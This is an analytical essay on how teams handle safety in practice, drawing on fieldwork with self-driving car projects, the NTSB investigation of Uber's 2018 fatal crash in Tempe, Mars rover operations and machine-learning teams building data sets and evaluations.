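On 10 March 2014, Michael was at the wheel. His passengers were Both, a journalist and a colleague called Christian. The car was driving itself and slowed down for another car that had right of way from a side street. The other driver made a friendly gesture to let them go first. Michael took over and drove on, calling it an "interesting situation". He told the journalist that if he had not intervened, the car "would have waited forever".

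The software represented every other road user as an obstacle with a position, a speed and a direction. At a junction, it checked certain areas of the map for obstacles with right of way and held the car back as long as it found one there. A wave of the hand doesn't change an obstacle's position, speed or direction, so the software would have kept Michael's car waiting even though the other driver was waiting for it to go.

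This case shows unusually clearly how work as imagined differs from work as done. The car followed the traffic code exactly, while the two human drivers departed from it and quickly settled the matter with eye contact and a gesture. Nobody was in danger, and Michael intervened only to avoid holding up other people. But the polite driver had been communicating with Michael, and if the driver's seat were empty, there would be nobody to wave to. Michael also intervened so smoothly that a team looking only for emergencies could easily have missed it.

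The other incident happened a few days earlier, during a rehearsal for a journalist's visit. It was filmed, so the account does not rely on memory. The car began a U-turn, and Christian, watching the laptop, confirmed that the software had detected an oncoming car: "yes, he sees him." In the second half of the turn, the car braked briefly for no reason anyone could see. "Every time, he sees something here," said Michael. Christian suggested the kerb. Michael thought it was more likely a bush or a tree, then decided that it must be something on the street that they had to give way to. They looked at the odd readings on the screen and discussed possible causes until the car stopped at a traffic light. Then they agreed to leave it, because the underlying problem would soon be fixed.

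Both is mostly interested in how the two men called the car "he", which let them discuss a complicated system without saying which part of it they meant. The end of the conversation seems more important for safety. "Every time" implies that the car had braked there before and that the crew had got used to it, which is how the normalization of deviance began at NASA. Michael and Christian may have had good reason to expect a fix, but they had not worked out what the car was braking for, so they could not be sure the fix would stop the braking. Both does not report whether it did.

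There is a case for what they did, because the braking was brief, the street was quiet, and such a small team could not investigate every oddity. But when describing a worst case to Both, every safety driver gave the example of unexpected braking with another vehicle close behind.

He also describes, without remarking on it, Michael pointing at the laptop while the car accelerated out of the turn and passed a cyclist. Michael may have looked away from the road for only a second. But the co-pilot was there so that Michael, as safety driver, could watch the road, and Michael was looking at the screen too because of a puzzling fault.

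### What the safety driver knows

Under the safety concept, the safety driver could cut off the computers and take over by pressing the brake or the accelerator. He largely had to decide for himself when to do so.

Thomas told Both that when he drives an ordinary car, he knows almost exactly what he is going to do and only has to watch the others. In the self-driving car, he also had to think about what his own vehicle might do, and whether the worst possibility would be dangerous. He compared himself to a driving instructor, but thought an instructor's job was slightly easier because a learner is unlikely to pull the wheel hard to one side for no reason. The car had never done this, but in theory it could.

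Much of the safety driver's skill lay in watching the traffic behind the car. The software kept a following distance that depended on the car's speed, so it braked if someone cut in, whereas a human driver would often accept the smaller gap for a moment. If another vehicle was too close behind, the safety driver would not have time to prevent a collision once the braking had started, so he had to take over before anything had gone wrong. He judged when to do this from the gaps in front and behind and his prediction of what the software would do. Michael said he could let it brake on a motorway with nobody behind.

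Some of this is not strictly tacit knowledge, since the drivers explained it quite well when Both asked them. A team could easily write "watch the car behind" in a manual, but would find it harder to specify how small a gap is too small. Thomas said only that a situation was sometimes "just too extreme", and admitted that he might be too cautious in such cases. Roger Boisjoly had similar trouble saying how cold was too cold for a booster seal.

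According to Both, safety drivers face a dilemma. If they take over early, they keep everyone safe but don't find out whether the car would have coped, which is what the trial is meant to establish. If they wait to see, they may take over too late. Both compares the job to holding your hands near a child who is learning to walk.

Experience does not remove the dilemma and may make one side of it worse. Michael said he had quickly come to trust the car a great deal. He knew it made mistakes, but they did not surprise him because he knew how it reacted in different situations. He had to keep reminding himself that this was a trial and that something unforeseen could still go wrong. He at least worked on the software himself, unlike many of the safety drivers companies later hired, including the one in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

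The team used recordings from the road in its simulations, which might partly resolve the dilemma. After an early takeover, someone could replay the scene and see what the software would have done. But the other road users in a recording cannot react to the simulated car, so the replay becomes less reliable once that car behaves differently from the recorded one. The dilemma also makes it hard to judge a self-driving car by how often its safety driver intervenes, because the number depends partly on how nervous the driver is.

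The team had deliberately left other safety questions alone. Thomas's examples were how a spare laptop could take over when others failed, and how anyone could verify that a gigantic neural network would always work. The inspectors had raised the second question, but he said the team was "not even asking" it yet. The team first wanted to see whether the method could work at all, and he expected the car industry to make such systems reliable. Widder and Nafus found a similar habit among AI engineers, who left problems to someone further along the supply chain. Setting these questions aside was reasonable for a small research group, but it meant that the team depended heavily on the safety driver's attention when the car was on the street.

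### Stories about odd situations

Team members passed on much of what they knew by telling stories. Michael told a particularly popular one to Both in February 2013, while they smoked outside the office. On the car's first self-driven trip on Berlin's city motorway in heavy snow, the markings of the three lanes had disappeared, and the other drivers had sensibly formed two queues. The car kept driving between them, in what had been the middle lane.

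The car was following its map, and other vehicles affected its course only if they were in the way. Neither queue blocked the middle lane, so nothing in the software made the car join one. A safety driver can therefore expect the car to keep following the lane markings even when everyone else ignores them.

Most of the team's stories were of this type. They could be very short, the car was always the main character, and they were usually about a situation it could not handle. Members told them to each other to discuss the car's peculiarities, and told some of them in popular articles and at public events. Both considers this storytelling an essential part of the work, and he is probably right. The snow story combines facts about the map, obstacle detection and Berlin drivers that would probably end up in three different places in written documentation.

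Stories are an unreliable way to store safety knowledge, though. People repeat the snow story because it is funny, but are unlikely to repeat the one about the brakes coming on briefly during a U-turn. Knowledge also leaves with the people who have it, and many members had left for well-paid jobs in the car industry when the grant ended. In 2013, a television crew asked to film the car being controlled by a tablet computer, as in one of the project's videos. The software was old and faulty, so Stefan and Michael decided to ask the former colleague who had written it for help. The effect of the stories on safety is plausible but unproven, because Both does not describe a safety driver acting on a story he had heard.

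### Demonstrations and deadlines

The deadlines that Both observed came mainly from demonstrations. Thomas said that the team gave journalists rides about five times a year, and each ride required preparation and a rehearsal to see, as Michael put it, "if everything still works". The unexplained braking happened during one of these rehearsals. It may have received so little attention partly because it would have done little to disrupt a journalist's visit.

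The team's most intense deadline came before Both's time there. In 2007, the team tried to qualify for a robot car competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Stefan recalled that they tested one junction over and over until, after about 25 hours, the alternator went up in smoke. The judges gave them another day, and they spent the next night testing again. In the morning, sunlight on the wet ground made everything look yellow to the car, which was searching for yellow lines. It drove five metres, turned right and stopped. Once the ground was dry, the car could at least drive in a circle, and three weeks later the team heard that it had qualified.

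Stefan told this as a heroic tale six years later, and Both admits encouraging him with sympathetic reactions. The story is weak evidence of what happened that night but good evidence of what the team admired. Working until the thing runs is a useful attitude in a competition, but it would be dangerous in a safety driver, whose main qualification is being alert.

The project's videos were more misleading than its live demonstrations. One of them is a mock-heroic account of the car's journey to the Brandenburg Gate. In a scene on the old airfield, nobody is visible in the driver's seat and the caption reads "It needs no driver", but Thomas was crouching out of sight with his finger on an emergency stop button. Later scenes do include a safety driver, but the caption describes him as merely following the action. The video also presents the car as recognising traffic lights by itself. Benjamin,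 who programmed this, told Both that finding the lights in the camera image had been the hardest part, and that he had made it easier by marking their positions on the map beforehand.

In a second video, a man uses a tablet to call an empty car to his hotel. The team could not legally film the empty car driving on a public road, so the video shows its journey only as an icon moving across a map.

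These videos leave out most of what Both saw from the back seat, including the map corrections, the restarted sensor and the interventions. They also make a capability that may have worked only once look permanent. Journalists who rode in the car got a more accurate picture. The journalist on board on 10 March 2014 saw Michael take over because of the positioning error and again because of the polite driver, and heard the reason each time.

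Team members knew how promotional videos work. Stefan was indignant about a Google video in which a blind man appeared to ride without a safety driver, and Benjamin replied that it was only promotional. The team's own videos eventually caused trouble with other researchers, one of whom wrote to ask, "is your project a real project?" Thomas raised this at a team meeting in August 2014. Members then redesigned the website to put research first and moved the videos to a page of past projects.

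People outside the car had even less information than the viewers of the videos. Haugland (2021), in a review of *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive*, observes that the book treats encounters with other road users mainly for what they mean to the car and its crew. The cyclist and the polite driver had not agreed to take part in a trial, and Both's fieldwork included no interviews with people in their position.

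### Deciding in advance on Mars

Other studies of robotics laboratories seem to add little about safety, judging by what Both draws from them. He cites Kathleen Richardson's finding that roboticists are "profoundly optimistic about their practices" and Andreas Bischof's work on how they use video demonstrations. Optimism is relevant to how people treat a warning, but neither point concerns how a laboratory prevents accidents.

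The sociologist Janet Vertesi's fieldwork at NASA is more helpful. She spent 2006 to 2008 with the team that operated the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, according to New Books Network's introduction to her 2015 book, *Seeing Like a Rover*. Much of the book is about how scientists work with the rovers' pictures, but the team also used the pictures to decide where to drive, and a bad decision could end the mission.

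A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could take over from a rover in trouble. The team had to settle the risks beforehand, at a daily meeting where they planned the next day's activities within tight limits on power and communication. Mazzotti explains in a review of *Seeing Like a Rover* that the scientists mainly wanted information, while the engineers mainly wanted the rover to survive. The team had to rebalance risk and investigation every day, according to Times Higher Education's *Seeing Like a Rover*.

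The meeting ended with a ritual in which each member had to say whether they were "happy" with the plan, and the rover would not move until everyone was. Mazzotti adds that there was a clear way to proceed if somebody was not. This was better than the arrangement on the night before the Challenger launch, when silence was treated as consent.

It is not foolproof, because people can say they are happy when they are not. In a set of slides, Vertesi quotes a member of one consensus-run mission as saying that it is all negotiation and "it helps to sound enthusiastic". Someone with a vague worry about a slope might well keep quiet to avoid spoiling the mood.

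The team also felt pressure to get as much done as possible. The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover* attributes this partly to budgets and partly to the constant threat that a rover would fail, which members called "the sniper" because it could strike at any time. Such a threat could make a team more protective of a rover, but it could also make them more eager to use it before it fails.

Rover operators, like Berlin's safety drivers, had a feel for their machine. They worked out manoeuvres by moving their own arms and feet, and some described the rovers' mechanical faults almost as their own aches. Michael similarly said "we" had to give way when he meant that the software had to. The rover team had time to compare these impressions before a rover moved, whereas Michael often had to act immediately and alone.

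Vertesi later compared the rover team with one that ran a spacecraft at Saturn. In an interview with Owens (2025), in *How Organizations & Teams Shape Science*, she says that many of the Saturn scientists distrusted consensus because it flattened differences of opinion. They instead negotiated over shares of the spacecraft's time. NASA has since flown orbiters with teams organised like the Mars one, and rovers with teams more like the Saturn one, so how a team reaches decisions is to some extent a choice, although people on each mission told Vertesi that the type of spacecraft left them none.

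The reviews and the interview contain no evidence that consensus made the rovers safer, and agreement alone is not much protection. Michael and Christian also agreed when they stopped looking for the cause of the braking. The rover meetings did have an advantage over the Berlin project, because some of the people who had to agree were engineers whose first concern was the rover's survival. In Berlin, the safety driver had to protect everyone on the road while giving the experiment a chance to run.

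## Self-driving car companies and their safety drivers

At the Berlin university project, the man in the driver's seat usually also worked on the software. Companies that test self-driving cars tend to split the two jobs, hiring experienced drivers to watch the car on public roads while engineers decide how it will behave. A company's safety driver therefore faces risks that the engineers created, and depends on them to fix whatever goes wrong.

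### Twenty-six drivers in China

For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022. Two of the researchers first visited a site to watch the work, but the team held all the interviews online because of the pandemic. Each interview lasted about an hour. The team found the drivers through professional communities, social media and personal contacts. Nine had already left the job, so they had less to lose by speaking.

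New drivers trained for weeks or months, mostly in how to operate the car safely. Their companies taught them little about how the software worked. One company warned its drivers that the radar often missed low objects, but one driver found the warning hard to use on the road and only really learned the problem by being startled. Another driver needed about a year to get to know the car. The engineers kept updating the software and gave drivers only a rough idea of what was new, so the drivers had to discover its latest weaknesses in traffic.

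In Berlin, safety drivers largely decided for themselves how early to take over from the car. Some of the Chinese companies had a policy on this. One wanted its drivers to take over later, so engineers could see exactly what the car did wrong. Another told them to take over at the first doubt. Drivers mostly followed these instructions when little was at stake, but ignored them in an emergency. Twenty-one drivers said they would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. One driver admitted to sometimes letting the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, despite knowing this was wrong.

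The drivers' statements about their own attention are harder to accept. Twenty-four said that supervising the car took much more attention than ordinary driving, and few reported that their concentration ever dropped. Laboratory studies have often found the opposite. Chu and colleagues suggest that the drivers stayed alert because the danger was real, the city streets were busy, and they rarely spent more than an hour at a time at the wheel. They also acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit lapses. Camera footage from the car would be better evidence on this point than interviews.

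Many of the risks came from people who were not in the car. According to the drivers, the developers did not have to take part in road tests. In one remote session, an engineer told a driver that the car was fixed when it was not, and the driver nearly hit an obstacle. The driver said he prayed every morning to come home safely. After one update, the car had many strange problems that the engineers could not explain. Other road users sometimes stopped in front of a test car to see how it would react. The software also drove cautiously, which made the cars slow and quick to stop, so they were more likely to be hit from behind.

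Drivers also took much of the blame. Chinese traffic law did not hold the car responsible, so the safety driver was liable even for violations the software caused. One driver's company paid compensation for this but could not restore the points on his licence, which matter a great deal to someone who drives for a living. Eight of the 26 drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. One pointed out that a driver who takes over just before a crash may have helped to cause it, but one who doesn't has failed to do the job. Two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

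Penalties like these may make drivers more careful, but they also give them a reason to keep quiet about close calls. The field staff in Provan's story responded to blame this way, reporting only what they could not hide. Chu and colleagues do not say whether the safety drivers did the same. Hiding close calls would have been harder for them, because the car recorded every takeover for the engineers to analyse.

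Such a record shows less of what the driver had noticed beforehand, and that knowledge reached the engineers unevenly. One driver was delighted when a fault disappeared a few days after he reported it. Another had reported several times that the car handled a particular intersection badly, but nothing had changed. The fault may have been difficult to fix, but the driver heard no explanation and felt ignored. Engineers rode along on some tests, and drivers learned most of what they knew about the technology from talking with them.

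Some drivers also hesitated to speak up. One sometimes had ideas about what was causing a fault, but because he was not a professional engineer, he told no one until he was absolutely certain. Managers at NASA had demanded numbers before they would act on a concern. This driver held himself to a similar standard of proof without being asked, so the engineers did not hear his suspicions when they could most easily have checked them.

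### What Nissan's engineers could use

Nissan hired social scientists to try to get knowledge of how people behave on the street into its software. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016) describe their own work at the company's research centre in Silicon Valley in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*. Their group filmed people at city intersections, interviewed some of them on the spot, and travelled with others as they drove or walked. The aim was a car that would fit smoothly into traffic without being pushy or endlessly polite.

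The engineers eagerly took up one of the group's findings. At an American four-way stop, cars are supposed to cross in the order they arrive. But when a crossing car blocks the car whose turn is next, a third car that arrived later will often cross at the same time, since the blocked car cannot move anyway. The researchers called this "piggybacking". It breaks the rule, but other drivers accept it and traffic flows better. The software already tracked the order of arrival and whether the path was clear, so the engineers could code the practice fairly easily.

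Other observations were much harder to use. In one, two women stepped into the road and stopped, and one of them pointed at something. A waiting driver understood that they were working out where to go, and drove on. To reach the same conclusion, the software would have had to recognise that the women were together. In another, a woman took a large step into the road behind a parked car. Any human driver could see that she was walking round to the driver's door, but as a moving object she looked like a hazard.

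The engineers asked for diagrams listing the states a person could be in, such as "waiting" or "crossing", and what moved them from one to the next. The social scientists had not been trained to make these and did not know exactly which actions the software could detect. They also thought the diagrams left out most of what mattered. Without diagrams, the engineers tended to set the observations aside as "compelling yet rather irrelevant". This was reasonable, since their sensors could not pick up that much detail, but it meant that whether a finding counted depended largely on whether the software could already represent it.

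The group's greatest success inside the company was a strip of lights on the outside of the car. The researchers had wanted to use it for negotiation between the car and pedestrians, as drivers do with a glance or a wave, but the car could not perceive and respond quickly enough. The strip therefore only shows what the car is about to do. Nissan put it on a concept car at the Tokyo Motor Show in October 2015. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin admit that nobody yet knew whether it would help on the road, and they do not report that any car piggybacked in traffic. They were assessing their own work, but their account is fairly credible because so much of it concerns what failed.

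In *Humanizing autonomy*, an MIT thesis on the social scientists and engineers who work on self-driving cars, Stayton (2020) argues that the right behaviour for a car depends on whose perspective you take. A driver stuck in a queue will probably like a car that piggybacks on the one in front, but a pedestrian waiting for a gap may not.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one safety driver on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own data,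 which shows how the software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
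| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

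Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians cross mid-block. The company's training course for safety drivers included motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they often met real ones. Uber's cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times. This knowledge was explicit, and it was much easier to code than the case of the two women deciding where to go. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software so that it treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In the company's simulation, the software of September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

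Uber had therefore trained its drivers for a danger that it had left out of the software. The NTSB does not explain how this happened. A company can defend such a gap in an unfinished system if the safety driver reliably covers it, but Uber had also weakened the other protections.

The company had limited what the software could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software first waited one second to check that the danger was real and to give the safety driver time to take over. It did not alert the driver at the start of that second. If the collision was still avoidable after the wait, the software braked as hard as the design allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

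Uber said it had done this to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The concern was legitimate, because in the previous year and a half the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. But Uber's cars would now brake late, and sometimes hardly at all, so they needed something else to stop them.

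The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, the British firm Thatcham Research re-created the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed down significantly. Uber resolved the conflict between the systems before it resumed testing in December 2018, by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would have priority.

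### One driver instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual. Uber then introduced a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB this was an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

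The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a layer of protection and given the remaining driver more to do. The second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence also reminded the driver to pay attention and made it much harder to watch television.

The driver in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. In-car video showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. Interviews alone would have given investigators only her account, which is a good reason to be cautious about the 24 Chinese drivers' reports that they paid closer attention than usual.

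Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. It had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although using a phone while operating a car was officially grounds for dismissal. Finding so many violations with so few checks should have made Uber question the job itself as well as the 18 drivers. The driver in Tempe had never been reprimanded, and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

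This differs a little from the normalization of deviance at NASA, where engineers studied each damaged seal and persuaded themselves it was acceptable, whereas Uber's supervisors mostly did not look. The NTSB calls the driver's state *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, applied the term to the company in a separate statement. He thought Uber had dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well.

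### The board's judgement

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which it thought drugs might have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

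This order of causes is debatable. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent or reduce the collision, so the driver's conduct mattered. But it also reviewed decades of research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving. If the research is right, a company that relies on one person to monitor automation for hours should expect some of its drivers to stop watching.

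There is extensive evidence of a poor safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. The unit seldom applied its drug-testing policy, even after the crash.

However, "safety culture" is a rather circular explanation. The NTSB inferred the culture mainly from missing plans and checks, then used it to explain why they were missing. Diane Vaughan reconstructed how NASA's engineers came to believe that their seals were safe. The NTSB says much less about what Uber's managers believed when they decided that one driver was enough, apart from the reasons the company gave afterwards.

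Uber's reforms after the crash mixed what Rae and Provan would call administrative and physical safety work. Uber made its phone policy a separate document that each driver had to sign. The driver in Tempe already knew the rule, so a signature would probably have made little difference. A new camera system seems more useful, because when the driver looks away for several seconds, it sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber also went back to two people per car, limited each driver to four hours at the wheel per shift, and allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop.

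### What reporters heard about deadlines

None of the NTSB's 19 findings concerns a deadline. The evidence of schedule pressure at Uber comes from journalists, who relied on internal documents and on employees, most of them anonymous.

According to Autofile, a trade publication, the New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 20 kilometres per human intervention. Managers there also reportedly wanted to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a faultless ride in April. Matousek, citing the same reporting in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking...*, writes that some staff were worried about the change to one person per car. ABC15 carried a later New York Times account of documents showing that Uber was pushing its cars to cover more miles and hoped for approval to test a taxi service in Arizona by the end of the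 year. All these accounts rely on one newspaper, so they do not corroborate each other.

Business Insider based its own reporting on seven current and former employees, emails and meeting notes. It reported allegations that senior managers had ignored many warnings because they were preoccupied with giving Khosrowshahi a pleasant "ride experience". Matousek and Bort write in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that this preoccupation was part of the reason for turning off emergency braking.

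That seems to contradict the official explanation, but both could be true. A car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is dangerous to the vehicle behind and unpleasant to ride in, so the same setting would have solved both problems. The NTSB took its account of the false alarms from Uber, which was a party to the investigation and had little reason to volunteer that it was also trying to please its chief executive. The employees may have had grievances too. It is fairly well established that Uber's staff were preparing for an important demonstration, but much less certain that this determined how the car braked.

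*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes an email, leaked to the technology site The Information, that warned top managers about frequent accidents. The 37 incidents in the NTSB's report make this plausible. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, which a manager could easily have read as good news about the software. The figure would be less reassuring if many of those vehicles hit a car that had stopped for no reason, but the NTSB did not count how many did.

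### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

The timeline of Herzberg's death exists because a federal agency obtained the data from Uber. The public record of most crashes is much less detailed. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes American reporting forms that provide little beyond basic facts, such as who made the car and whether anyone was hurt. Even the most comprehensive public data sets omit the speed at the moment of the crash and information about the safety driver. An outsider could not use them to discover that a car had repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian.

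Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviews suggested that the companies had little wish to share data, whereas earlier efforts had concentrated on better tools for sharing it. Engineers put a lot of work into selecting and preparing the records, which can reveal how a company trains and improves its software. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their employers.

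Twelve people cannot represent an industry, but they had little reason to invent such an unflattering motive. That motive is less surprising than the finding that sharing data was politically difficult even inside a company, because the data had cost so much to produce. This difficulty could easily keep one team from learning about a hazard that another team knew about, though Uber's trainers and engineers may not have had this problem.

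Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could share dangerous situations, for instance on a common simulation platform, without revealing how their software handles them. Uber could share the scene of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and every other developer could then test its own cars against it.

### Waymo's record

By late 2026 Waymo was running a large commercial service with nobody in the driver's seat. In the company's own published comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has also issued several safety recalls.

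Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which weakens one concern a reader might take from the fieldwork. Researchers in Berlin and at Nissan showed how much drivers rely on glances, gestures and guesses about other people's intentions, so a reader might reasonably conclude that a car without this understanding must be more dangerous than a human driver. Either Waymo's cars handle these situations better than the earlier cars did, or most misunderstandings end in delay and annoyance. For someone deciding whether to allow such cars on city streets, the crash figures should count for more than awkward moments at junctions.

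The figures are less informative about how a company handles warnings. Before March 2018, Uber's record also looked reassuring to anyone who counted only serious harm, because its cars had rarely hit anything. Waymo's evidence is far stronger because it covers so many miles, and a similar weakness in its ordinary driving would probably have shown up by now. But an average over past miles is a poor guide to situations the cars have seldom met, or to a fault that a software update introduces into the whole fleet at once.

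Suppose police officers are holding back traffic and a driverless car tries to get around them. The officers are communicating with drivers, as the polite driver in Berlin was, and a car that does not understand them could put them in serious danger. But if nobody was hurt, the incident would not be counted as an injury crash. Recall counts are also ambiguous, because a company that looks harder for faults may issue more recalls. To learn how carefully Waymo looks for faults, a researcher would have to see what its staff do when a car behaves oddly and no one gets hurt.

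## Machine-learning teams building data sets and tests

A machine-learning team writes few of the rules its software will follow. It collects examples, trains a model on them and scores the model on more examples. Much of the team's judgement therefore goes into deciding what the model should predict, which examples to use and what counts as a good answer. The final score shows very little about these decisions, so a few researchers have tried to watch teams make them.

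### From a business question to a prediction

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and describe its project on special financing for car loans. They explain the general problem with a hiring example. An employer wants to find good employees, but a model can only predict what somebody has measured. The employer may settle on sales figures because they are easy to obtain, and the team then builds a model to predict sales, leaving out anything else that makes an employee good.

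The people on these machine-learning projects kept renegotiating what the model should predict, but rarely discussed openly whether one version would be fairer than another. The available data and methods shaped that choice as much as the original goal did. The most widely used guide to data-mining projects lists turning a goal into a prediction task as the first step but gives few instructions for doing so, and practitioners have called the process an art.

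Testing can miss a poor choice of target. Suppose a police force wants to predict crime but trains a model to predict arrests instead. If officers arrest people from one group more readily than others, the training data are biased. The test data usually come from the same arrest records, so the model can score well by predicting arrests, and the score does not measure how often it is wrong about crime. Adding more test data from those records would not fix this.

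*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when data problems reach a finished product. Between May and July 2020, the researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI for purposes such as detecting cancer and landslides. They call a data problem a *data cascade* when its effects build up and appear later, often after release. In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

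Of the 53 interviewees, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project. The second figure is more troubling than the first, which partly reflects a broad definition of a cascade and the interviewees' average of over four years working in AI. Sambasivan and colleagues think most cascades were avoidable and blame incentives that gave developers recognition for new models but little for careful data work.

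Later studies, based on interviews rather than observation, mostly support these findings. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, interviewed 12 practitioners at a semiconductor company and found 16 recurring problems in how they worked together, the worst being unclear roles and responsibilities. The researchers also summarise an earlier study of 28 organisations, in which model requirements were often vague or kept changing.

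*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of prediction target as a stage that needs its own tests. For example, a bank that predicts missed loan payments as a substitute for creditworthiness could check whether that target also predicts related outcomes. This check would catch some bad targets, but it would miss any bias that the related outcomes share.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

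*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest observation of a team working with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind most chatbots. One of the researchers joined the team, at a private American university, from June to August 2025. She went to its daily meetings, read its messages and spent about 71 hours observing.

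The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise university staff on their teaching. Its advice was meant to resemble that of the consultants at the university's teaching centre. The developers were not experts in teaching, so they depended on the consultants to judge its answers.

They first wanted recordings of real consultations, both to train the model and to compare its answers with. The centre held consultations every day, but recording them would have required consent and might have put people off. Staff sometimes came with problems that could damage their careers. The developers therefore gave up on recordings and worked through a series of substitutes:

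| Source of conversations | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real consultations | None | Recording could have damaged trust |
| Staged consultations | Four participants | Too few, and slow to clean up |
| Experts typing replies to a simulated teacher | More than 130 conversations, from 18 experts | Useful for evaluation, but too few and too similar for training |
| Artificial conversations modelled on the experts' replies | 1,000 | The team trained the model on them |

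Szymanski and colleagues call the staged consultations and the simulator *workarounds*, the first of four practices they identify. These workarounds protected people who had come to the centre for help, but they also changed what the team could learn. One expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a time because the problems repeated, and looked for the more interesting ones. If others did the same, the data would be short of dull but common questions. The experts also said that much of their real work depended on confidentiality and trust, which hardly matter in a conversation with a program.

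The developers called the typed conversations "gold standard" data. They knew how they had obtained the conversations, but someone who joined the project later could easily assume the name was accurate.

The second practice was to use artificial data to make up for scarce expert input. The team did not have time to check the 1,000 artificial conversations and looked only at what the model produced after training. A mistake in the conversations could therefore have passed into the model unnoticed. If the chatbot then gave strange advice, the developers would have had trouble telling whether it came from an expert, the artificial conversations or the training itself.

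The third practice was writing the criteria for a good answer together with experts. The developers had drafted criteria from online advice but found them too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, who revised the draft. The experts then compared the chatbot's answers with scores from an automated judge, a second language model that applied the criteria.

The experts sometimes disagreed with the automated judge and tried to reword the criteria. But they could not see how a new wording would change the scores, so they made only small edits. Some also found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. Some of what a consultant knows about good advice is probably tacit, and so hard to turn into written criteria. One of the developers guessed that expert help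 would raise the quality of the criteria from about six out of ten to nine.

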